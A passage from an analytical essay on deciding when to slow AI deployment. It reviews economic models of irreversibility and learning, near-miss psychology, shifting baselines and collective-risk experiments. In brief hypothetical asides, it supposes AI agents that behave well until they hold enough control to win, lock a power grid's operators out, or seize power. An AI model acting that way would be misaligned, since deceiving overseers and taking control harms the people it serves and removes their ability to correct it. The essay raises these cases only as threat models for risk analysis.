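where E means the average over what might turn out to be true, and "close" and "keep" stand for the second-year results. The first term is what the operators can expect if they choose after learning the truth, which is $8 million. The second is what they can expect if they choose in ignorance. Closing would then be worth 10 − 14 = −$4 million, so they would keep the rooms and get nothing. The information is worth $8 million, more than the $6 million they forgo by not closing at once. This value can never be negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

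The more people expect to learn, the more they should keep their options open. Economists call this general result the *irreversibility effect*. Arrow and Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, established it for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have disputed since 1980 whether it also holds when people can choose any amount. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are special cases.

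Waiting may also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of global warming, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending on controls that may prove unnecessary but allows irreversible warming. With AI, a country that waits might lose a lead it cannot regain, or people might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. The OECD chapter also states that there is nothing to gain from waiting if it will not resolve the uncertainty, so everything above depends on whether it will.

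### Whether harm shows up before people use the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous flaw, and some of the sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, the probability μ that one is coming falls according to

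dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there were going to be one. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck.

In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, the average wait for it is 20 years, and half the sectors that adopted the technology could not switch back. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible losses grow along with the benefits.

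These decades are much longer than a critical period of a year and a half. At the same rate of learning, eighteen quiet months would lower the probability of disaster only from 20% to about 19%. Slow adoption would still be right, but the planner would learn little during the period.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at this rate however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which harm is discovered only through use. In the grid example, this would mean that the agents' fault appears only after the manual rooms have closed. If the operators waited a year, they would learn nothing and face the same choice, having lost a year of savings. With all the figures unchanged, waiting is worth nothing and closing at once is worth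 $6 million. Closing at once is now the better choice, although the probability, the damage and the permanence of the step are the same as before.

Gans's own model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share adopted. Take a benefit of 1 per unit of adoption, damage of 5 if AI is harmful, and a planner who gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 20%. If the planner can learn from use and undo the adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to

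(1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 5.9 ≈ 32%

where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period. The planner accepts a likely loss now in return for knowing what to do later.

If adoption is permanent, the planner should adopt fully only when the probability of harm is below about 12%. At 20%, where a planner who could not learn would be indifferent, the best choice is to adopt at half scale, which gives some chance of finding the harm and leaves half the economy free of it. Gans's results for the first period, compared with a planner who cannot learn at all, are:

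| How harm comes to light | Adoption can be undone | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab, with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Here, an optimist would adopt without learning anything more, and a pessimist would not. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment belongs in the top left cell. If dependence on AI grows and is hard to reverse, the decision moves to the right-hand column. Better testing before release moves it to the bottom row.

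### How much a small trial reveals

A trial seems to allow learning while limiting the risk of irreversible loss. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article by Gans for general readers, recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats a single company's pilot as a way to learn before deciding whether to deploy fully.

Suppose the grid's operators close a tenth of the control rooms, and any fault in the agents would certainly appear there. The operators save $1 million in the first year. If the agents are sound, which has a probability of 0.8, the operators close the rest and save $10 million in the second year. If not, they lose a net $6 million in that one region. The trial is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = $7.8 million, almost as much as learning for free.

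Now suppose a trial on a tenth of the grid has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the fault, as in Gans's model. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of a fault falls only from 20% to about 18%, too little to justify closing the other rooms. The trial is worth $0.6 million, less than closing everything at once. Some faults would be this hard to expose in a small trial, for instance if agents caused trouble only when they controlled enough of the grid to interfere with one another, or if they behaved well until they had enough control to win.

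The case for learning through use also depends on how bad the harm can be. If the fault could do $1 billion of damage, closing every room would be worth −$180 million on average, and even the trial certain to expose the fault would be worth about −$11 million. As the damage d grows, Gans's threshold falls from 32% toward zero. If nobody survives the catastrophe, nobody can use the lesson in a second period.

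Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by letting time pass at the present scale. Neither can fully replace the other, because some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. The best policy caps how far a company may scale up in each period, and the regulator raises the cap as evidence comes in. This policy gives the best guaranteed result however the company learns and however much it plays down the harm. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because companies can easily revise their own thresholds.

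The proof requires a regulator who reads the evidence correctly. A regulator whose baseline kept shifting would keep raising the cap because nothing seemed unusual. Koh and Sanguanmoo remark that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, partly because stronger systems have not caused significant harm. By the arithmetic of near misses, this absence of harm is the weaker part of the evidence.

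If catastrophe lies beyond an unknown threshold, pausing may be perfectly safe, but it does not show where the threshold is. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) treats the same difficulty in the use of natural resources, where the user learns nothing new about the tipping point until the stock falls below its previous minimum. A pause would then be useful only for building protection or for finding a way to study the threshold without approaching it.

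### When there is more than one developer

Most of these models have a single planner, who can stop at will. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead has two companies that each choose when to stop advancing, where each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ends both businesses. The model assumes that everyone knows the hazard, so there is nothing to learn. When the hazard is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when its rival stops, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep advancing until disaster is certain, even though both would have preferred to stop.

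These models differ on whether a warning shot by itself would slow companies down, because they differ on how much a company keeps if it stops. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms the winner and the loser equally. A warning that makes disaster look more harmful therefore doesn't change how a company compares leading with following, and the race continues unless the warning brings in new rules, such as legal liability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can stop and still earn from the technology it already has. It stops once the hazard outweighs the growth in profit from going further, so a warning that raised both companies' estimates of the hazard should make them stop sooner.

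### The missing numbers

The parameters in all these models have to come from outside the model, and small differences in them can change the results greatly. In the first example, the total risk over 50 steps is about 27% if the risk falls by 2% at each step and about 57% if it rises by 2%. A short record would not be enough to distinguish those two trends. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that determine the best path. Gan's full-speed scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

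The hopeful view depends most on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates the consequences of different values during an eighteen-month rise in capability. If a regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe near or below 1% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year, safety research must by the end have cut the danger of the strongest system to about a fifty-seventh of its unprotected level, which takes nearly six halvings. At the productivity that Gan fitted to the forecasters' judgments, each halving takes about three months with all of a company's computing power. The research would then take about 17 months in total, and the regulator has 30 months, including the year of allowed delay.

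One policy that can keep both promises is to put all the computing power into safety first and then develop the technology at its original speed. When safety research is just productive enough for a version of this policy to work, the total risk is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

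## Experiments on how people read near misses and slow change

Psychologists have tested whether most people count near misses, as one chemical plant manager does, or only crashes, as the other does. They have also tested whether people overlook a change because it happens slowly.

### Rating a manager who was lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and both significantly better than the manager whose mission failed. An organization that promotes people based on such ratings will promote some of them because they were lucky.

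Pilots judge one another in much the same way. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes an experiment that Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey ran independently of Dillon and Tinsley. In it, 142 pilots read fictional stories about pilots who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The stories began identically, but in some the flight was uneventful, in others the pilot flew into cloud and managed to turn back, and in the rest the pilot flew into cloud and crashed. Participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk, but they rated those who turned back much like those who had met no trouble.

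Another 62 pilots predicted how three planned flights would end. Ten days later the researchers told them the outcomes and asked them to recall their predictions. When a flight had ended safely or in a crash, the pilots tended to remember giving that outcome a higher probability than they had. People who think they expected a result have little reason to change their minds because of it.

Judging a decision by its result is called *outcome bias*. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeats a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Each person in the original judged decisions with both good and bad outcomes, so they could have tried to be consistent. In the new version, each person saw only one outcome, and it still affected their ratings. This supports the contrast between success and failure, but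 it doesn't test whether people count a near miss as a success.

### Feeling safer at the same odds

People have nothing at stake when they rate a fictional manager, so Dillon and Tinsley also had students make risky choices of their own and offered them payoffs. The students ran a simulated rover mission, entering the rover's operations day by day, and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier option more often.

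Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating *calculated risk*, the probability of failure that a person works out from the data, from *felt risk*, how dangerous the situation seems. Suppose two operators calculate a 5% chance that a wheel will fail in a storm. The first finds 5% alarming and parks the rover. The second has read that an earlier rover came through several storms, thinks rovers can cope with a 5% risk, and drives on.

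Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. If the second operator were instead treating those storms as evidence that rovers are dependable, the calculated probability should fall too. They suggest that people feel risk through associations but calculate it by applying rules. If so, a more accurate risk estimate may do little to make an AI company more careful after a near miss, because its staff may already accept the estimate and feel less worried by it.

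In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) attributes the risky choices to *base-rate neglect*. People give too little weight to how often such ventures fail and too much to the details of the case in front of them. The two explanations are compatible, since a story about a rover that survived is both reassuring and specific.

The effect also appears in decisions about household safety. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who had information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. A Newswise press release, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, called the second group professional risk experts,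 a stronger description than the study's own. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Near-miss information still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost happened

A near miss can discourage or encourage precautions, depending on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people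 with different levels of expertise.

The researchers call the first kind a *resilient near miss*, because the escape seems to show that the system can withstand the hazard, and the second a *vulnerable near miss*, because it seems to show how easily the system could have failed. People can read the same event either way. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because some trees happen to shield it. Its owner might conclude that mudslides don't reach the house, or that the next one will if it comes down a few yards to the left.

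These results are less encouraging than they may seem. The clearest benefit of stressing vulnerability is that it keeps a harmless near miss from making people less careful. It is less certain whether it makes them more careful than having no information at all. In the first experiment of *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants facing a hurricane had no information about earlier near misses, learned of one that had done no harm, or learned of one with obvious bad consequences. Those who learned of the harmless near miss took fewer precautions than either of the other groups.

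In the same experiment, participants' general willingness to take risks did not differ among the three groups, but those who learned of the harmless near miss became more optimistic, and that optimism helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. If the optimism lasts, it could also weaken their response to the next warning. Ten partial failures would then give people far fewer than ten independent chances to learn. The experiment did not test how people respond to a series of near misses, so this is only a possibility.

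In the chemical plant example, where a technician happened to stay late, the company could truthfully report either that a member of staff detected and cancelled the faulty command before any harm occurred, or that the tank would have burst if the technician had gone home on time. The experiments suggest that the first report would make people at other plants less careful than no report at all, and the company has obvious reasons to prefer it. Publishing more reports of AI incidents would therefore not be enough to make people more cautious. The reports would also have to include what would have happened without the luck, and someone other than the company involved might have to write them.

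### Slow change in conduct and climate

A near miss is an event, but a slow change may give people nothing specific to react to. Many people illustrate this with the false story that a frog will let itself be boiled if the water heats gradually. A real frog becomes restless as the water warms and jumps out if it can.

Better evidence comes from four laboratory studies by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). Participants had to catch cheating by people who estimated the value of coins in jars and could gain by overstating it. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the overstatements grew gradually than when they jumped. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to participants failing to notice the change rather than deciding to tolerate it.

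The 2009 paper reports the closest experimental parallel to a company whose safety practice gets slightly worse with each release. Its evidence warrants caution, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after its business school concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies this. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but an independent replication would still be more useful than usual.

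*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) found that presentation alone can make a slow change easier to see. Participants saw equivalent warming trends either as a continuous record, such as a town's average winter temperature, or as a yes-or-no record, such as whether the town's lake froze each year. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from that group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

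The yes-or-no record seems to work by creating an illusion of a sudden shift. Viewers see a row of winters with ice, then a row with almost none, and infer that something changed in between, although the temperature rose steadily throughout. The figures are accurate, but viewers partly imagine the sharp break.

The operators of the power grid could use the same method. A chart showing that the share of switching decisions made by AI agents rose from 62% to 65% in a year might not alarm anyone. Each year, the operators could instead record whether the staff ran the grid for a day without the agents. Five years of "yes" followed by three of "no" would be hard to miss. But the lake study measured how large people thought a change was, not what they did about it. Somebody also has to choose the yes-or-no question before the answer changes.

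### How a standard moves when threats become rare or common

One well-known result seems to contradict the worry about moving baselines. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants after the first 200, those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The first study had data from only 21 students, but further studies found the same result.

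The effect also appeared in more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, people began to see more neutral faces as threats. When people reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies and the unethical ones became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people widen a concept as examples of it become rarer. On this evidence, a society with few AI accidents might become more sensitive to small ones.

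But when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, the effect reversed, and people became less likely to call a given dot blue. An increase is the direction that matters for a gradual critical period. If people judge AI incidents in the same way, an event that would have seemed serious in a quiet year will seem minor in a year full of worse ones. This result is therefore evidence for the moving baseline, even though people cite the study against it. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers tested the increase only with colored dots, not with threats or ethics.

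Two details of the study complicate the case against gradual danger. When the researchers made blue dots rarer all at once, people's standard for what counted as blue moved just as it did when the change was gradual. The standard also moved among people whom the researchers had told to stay consistent and paid for doing so. A company's idea of an acceptable risk may therefore change even if the company resolves to keep to its original one.

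The direction of this effect depends on whether people are told if they were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues recruited 60 people online for a similar task, in which the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, and analyzed the results of 51. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before, but with feedback after every dot, they called fewer of them blue. In a pilot version, the shift was about twice as large with feedback (1.2 standard deviations) as without it (0.6).

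Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less and less often, and compensate by saying it more. They think people with feedback instead notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms as blue dots become rare, so they become stricter about what they call blue. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. The results were similar, except that people who began with feedback and then lost it kept their stricter standard.

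Feedback can make people overlook rare dangers. In earlier research that Lyu and colleagues describe, people searching simulated X-ray images of bags missed a considerably larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in half. Experience does not reliably prevent this. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect fake identity documents when these are rare.

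*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reviews earlier research that found the opposite when targets are common, with people saying "yes" more readily. So a rising danger could make people more alert if they learn quickly and reliably which of their judgments were correct, which favors the hopeful view, or less alert if they don't, which favors the worried one.

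Feedback about AI is likely to be lopsided. A regulator who delays a model over a suspected fault will soon hear complaints if testers find nothing, but one who approves a model with a well-hidden fault may hear nothing for years. Regulators would then learn mainly about their false alarms, and would probably raise fewer of them. Investigating approved models thoroughly would correct some of this imbalance, but only for faults that investigators know how to find.

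Keeping a record of the original standard may not be enough to stop people's standards from shifting. Lyu and colleagues gave some participants examples to compare new cases with, and those participants' standards shifted anyway. A fixed measurement may work better, because whether a model passes a written test doesn't depend on what the person reading the result has become used to.

### Experts and real stakes

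Most participants in these experiments read a short description or looked at a screen, and had little to lose. An engineer who approves the release of a powerful AI system might think much harder. Some of the studies partly address this concern. Dillon and Tinsley found the same pattern in NASA staff as in students, the pilots judged the kind of decisions that can be fatal for pilots, and paying participants did not stop their standard for "blue" from shifting. But the NASA staff and pilots were rating other people's decisions. Few of the experiments involved experts making consequential decisions of their own.

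In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared people who had evacuated from a hurricane with people who answered survey questions about a hypothetical one, and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical hurricane. Written scenarios are therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect in real life, even if they get its direction right.

Studies of people who have had real near misses disagree on whether the experience raises or lowers their sense of risk. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland, of whom 106, about a quarter, had had a near miss on a farm in the past year. These students tended to see farm work as more dangerous than the others did. Between 78% and 91% of them reported a high level of risk, depending on the hazard. Someone nearly crushed by a bull probably sees the event as a disaster that almost happened without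 being prompted to. However, students who do more dangerous work would have more near misses and might rate the risk higher simply because of the work they do. The survey also measured only what students believed, so those who saw more danger may not have taken more care.

*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on how residents of northern California responded to aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. People who had come through the earthquake without substantial damage tended to expect that later shocks would do them little harm. This is close to the laboratory result, but it comes from people facing a real hazard.

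The two groups may have differed because the farm students had narrowly escaped injury, while many of the Californians had not been hit. If closeness to harm explains the difference, most people will experience AI near misses as the Californians did the earthquake, because they will read about a failed cyberattack or a cancelled command and find their own lives unchanged. The engineers who saw it happen may be badly frightened, but other people may decide what to do next.

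Companies and governments also make such decisions in groups, whereas these experiments mostly tested individuals. Dillon regards it as an open question which experience would prevail in a discussion between group members who had experienced a resilient near miss and others who had experienced a vulnerable one.

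## Experiments on whether groups act together without a clear danger point

People who all recognize a danger may still fail to act together. Those who worry about a gradual rise in danger think a sharp danger point would help rival AI companies know when to stop, and a gradual rise has no such point.

Economists study this problem with the *collective-risk game*. Each player receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common pot. If the total falls short of a target, everyone loses a large sum, including those who paid. The target represents the effort needed to avoid a danger point, such as the emission cuts that would prevent abrupt climate change. The experimenters can announce the exact target or say only that it lies within a range.

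### Why it matters whether players know the target

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group's pot, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot earned each player €0.05. If the pot held too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

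Without a target, an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05. Even a cheap chip costs its buyer twice what it returns to them, although it brings the group €0.50. A selfish player therefore buys nothing, but if all players do this, they end up poorer than if they had all bought cheap chips. This is a *free-rider problem*, in which each person gains by leaving the effort to others.

If the target is exactly 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each, a player who also buys 15 pays €6 and ends with €12.50. A player who buys only 14 saves €1 but loses €15.05. Nobody gains by buying fewer, so the players have a *coordination problem*, in which they want the same outcome and need only trust one another to buy their share. Barrett, writing on the theory behind the game, said that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The players may still fail,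 because a player who expects the others to buy nothing should buy nothing too.

Finally, suppose the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, while the group gains €2. Everyone would be better off if all ten players bought 20 chips. But a player who didn't buy the ten expensive ones would save €10 and give up only €2 on average. Players therefore have a reason to free-ride again, although the catastrophe is just as bad and the average target is still 150.

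### How precisely people must know the danger point

The students behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. When they knew that the target was 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the other two, a single player gave far less than promised. When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth reduced the probability of catastrophe only to 93%. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect, and all ten groups that faced a known target and a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20 avoided the catastrophe.

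Players with the uncertain target proposed an average of 166 chips for the group, compared with 152 among players who knew the target, and they also pledged slightly more. But 82% of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% of those who knew the target. If AI companies behave the same way, their public commitments will be a poor guide to whether they will slow down.

The same arithmetic predicts how wide the range can be before cooperation fails. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying an expensive chip therefore pays when

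0.05 + 15/R ≥ 1, or R ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to the two earlier cases, with ten groups for each:

| Target | Chips needed to be sure of safety | Average chips bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 groups safe |
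| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 groups safe; the other 6 had a 30% to 80% chance of safety |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | Catastrophe in all 10 groups |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | Catastrophe in all 10 groups |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | Catastrophe certain in 9 groups and 93% likely in the tenth |

Groups mostly cooperated when the target was uncertain by about 3% in either direction, but cooperation collapsed at about 7%. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 raised contributions by almost half but prevented no catastrophes. Better tests for dangerous AI abilities might likewise make developers somewhat more careful for years without getting rivals to stop together. Nobody can yet estimate to within a few percent how capable an AI agent would have to be to lock out a power grid's operators.

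However, the limit of 15.8 chips applies only to a €15 loss. With a €95 loss, buying the expensive chips would be worthwhile even if the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Relative to the cost of a pause, an AI catastrophe would be far worse than the loss in this game was relative to the price of the chips. Companies that believed in the danger might therefore cooperate even if they were very unsure where it begins. They might not if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely at any level of capability, or if stopping meant losing their whole business to a rival. The experiments kept the average loss at €15, so they did not test whether higher stakes would help.

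### A hidden danger point and no danger point

Having an unknown danger point is different from having none. A fish stock may collapse below some unknown size, whereas every extra ton of soot in the air does a little more harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared the two situations by adding a version of the game with no target and no catastrophe. Groups bought an average of 49 chips in that version, compared with 77 when the target was somewhere between 100 and 200.

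The possibility of a catastrophe made people try harder, but not nearly hard enough. Failure also cost much more. If everyone was selfish instead of cooperating fully, each player ended up €4 worse off with no target and €14 worse off with a hidden one.

A gradual critical period could resemble either version of the game. If people lose influence over society bit by bit, and the losses never suddenly become much worse, it is like the game without a target. If AI becomes able to seize power somewhere along a smooth rise in capability, it is like the game with a hidden target. But an abrupt danger can be hidden too, since if AI capability might jump to a catastrophic level at any time, developers know no better where to stop than during a slow rise. In these games, a sharp danger point helped only when the players knew in advance where it was, as physicists did with the first nuclear test.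 The results therefore support the worried view only when a gradual period is compared with an abrupt danger that people can see coming.

### What helps groups to cooperate

Communication helps most when people already want the same thing. In an earlier threshold game, published by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008, players could not communicate, and groups often failed to reach even a known target. Groups coordinated significantly better in a modified version from 2011 that let players communicate. But all of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could exchange proposals and pledges, and those facing a wide range of possible targets still failed.

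In another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the target reached it. Groups generally did worse when the target was uncertain, especially when players did not know the odds of the different possible targets. AI developers face this worst case, since they do not agree on the odds. Groups in the experiment coped better with uncertainty when members signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

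Early signals may be more useful in a gradual critical period than in an abrupt one, because companies have time to respond to one another. A company could delay one model and see whether its rivals did the same before deciding about the next. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had only one decision that counted, so they could not reward restraint or learn from a partial failure. In the hopeful view, learning from partial failures is the main advantage of small steps. The students were also ten strangers playing for small sums. Only a few companies lead in AI, which could make agreement easier, but each has far more to gain from breaking an agreement than the students did.

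Penalties can change which choice leaves a player better off. In the game with a target between 100 and 200, a player loses €0.80 on each expensive chip they buy, so a fine of more than €0.80 for each one they don't buy would make buying the better choice. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and to the rules on oil spills from tankers, which set technical standards that become more valuable to each country as others adopt them. Countries can use trade restrictions and technical standards without knowing where the danger point is, although they first have to agree on the rules.

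Early warnings could instead reduce uncertainty about the danger point. Barrett and Dannenberg are cautious about relying on them, because warning signals may fail, give false alarms, or arrive when there is little time left to act.

### The smoke-filled room

Players in these games knew the rules and could see one another's pledges. In a real emergency, people may not know whether anything is wrong or what the others think. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room while smoke came in through a vent. Grace (2021), citing Yudkowsky's summary, reports that 75% of the students who were alone responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real participants sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

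If the three people in each group had decided independently, and each had been as likely to respond as someone alone, at least one person would have responded in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in three of the eight groups. Latané and Darley thought that people took the calm of others as a sign that nothing was wrong. People may also have acted calm because they didn't want to look frightened, and so misled each other.

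Yudkowsky used the experiment in 2017 to argue that "there's no fire alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Most fire alarms go off when there is no fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Yudkowsky thinks an alarm still gets people to leave a building because it creates *common knowledge* that leaving is acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose every engineer at the power grid privately thinks automation has gone too far but assumes the others are content. If the director reads out the results of an anonymous staff survey that reveals their shared view at a meeting, the engineers learn nothing new about the grid, but they can now object without fear of being the only one.

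Yudkowsky expected that no event before AGI itself would do this for AI, because people could always dispute what a sign meant. MIRI's criteria for a warning shot similarly include a moment that people experience together.

Grace doubts that even real fire alarms give people common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another demonstration, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. This evidence is anecdotal, but it supports a more general objection. If people know that others often ignore alarms, hearing one cannot give them that common knowledge.

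Grace suggests that an alarm may help by giving cautious people an objective reason for their caution. If a model failed a published safety test, for example, an engineer could report the failure instead of admitting to a bad feeling about the model. Grace also thinks that concern usually grows without any alarm, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. Fear of looking foolish would then slow the response without preventing it, which is much more reassuring if the critical period lasts twenty years than if it lasts eighteen months.

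Common knowledge also cannot solve a free-rider problem. When the target was between 100 and 200, all the players knew the danger and the odds, and knew that the others knew them, yet nearly all the groups made catastrophe certain. An alarm might persuade companies to stop if each was only waiting for the others, but it would not persuade a company that expected to profit by continuing alone.

### When bystanders do act

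Later research found that groups are less passive when a danger is obvious. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation overall, but by less when people saw the situation as dangerous. Fischer and colleagues think people recognize dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly.

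The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with another person present did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. The presence of another person therefore made almost no difference when the danger was obvious. This counts against the idea that groups always fail to act, but it also suggests that they handle danger worst when it has no clear sign.

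Recordings of real conflicts complicate this explanation. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* reports that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of public conflicts caught on security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. It also cites a study in which the likelihood of intervention did not depend on how dangerous the incident was. This may be because even a minor street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent could be mistaken for steam.

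The 90% figure is the share of incidents in which at least one person intervened, which may be enough in a fight. An engineer who reports a dangerous fault in an AI system can likewise act alone, but a pause in AI development would need nearly every leading company to take part. Research on bystanders offers little evidence about that harder task because, according to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, most studies examine whether one individual will step in, and few examine how bystanders coordinate.

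## How organizations with many near misses have responded

An organization can keep records for decades, pay investigators, and write their findings into its rules. It might therefore learn from near misses even if its members, on their own, would find them reassuring.

### The strategy of small losses

Sitkin (1992), in *Learning through Failure*, argued that organizations learn best from small failures, because these attract attention and do only damage the organization can bear. After a success, people have no reason to examine what they did. A disaster makes them look, but it also makes them defend themselves, and the organization may not survive it.

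This applies only to failures that meet Sitkin's five conditions, as listed by Psych Safety, a website that covers research on safety at work. The failure must come from a well-planned action with a truly uncertain outcome, and the loss must be modest. People must also respond quickly and know the field well enough to learn from what happened.

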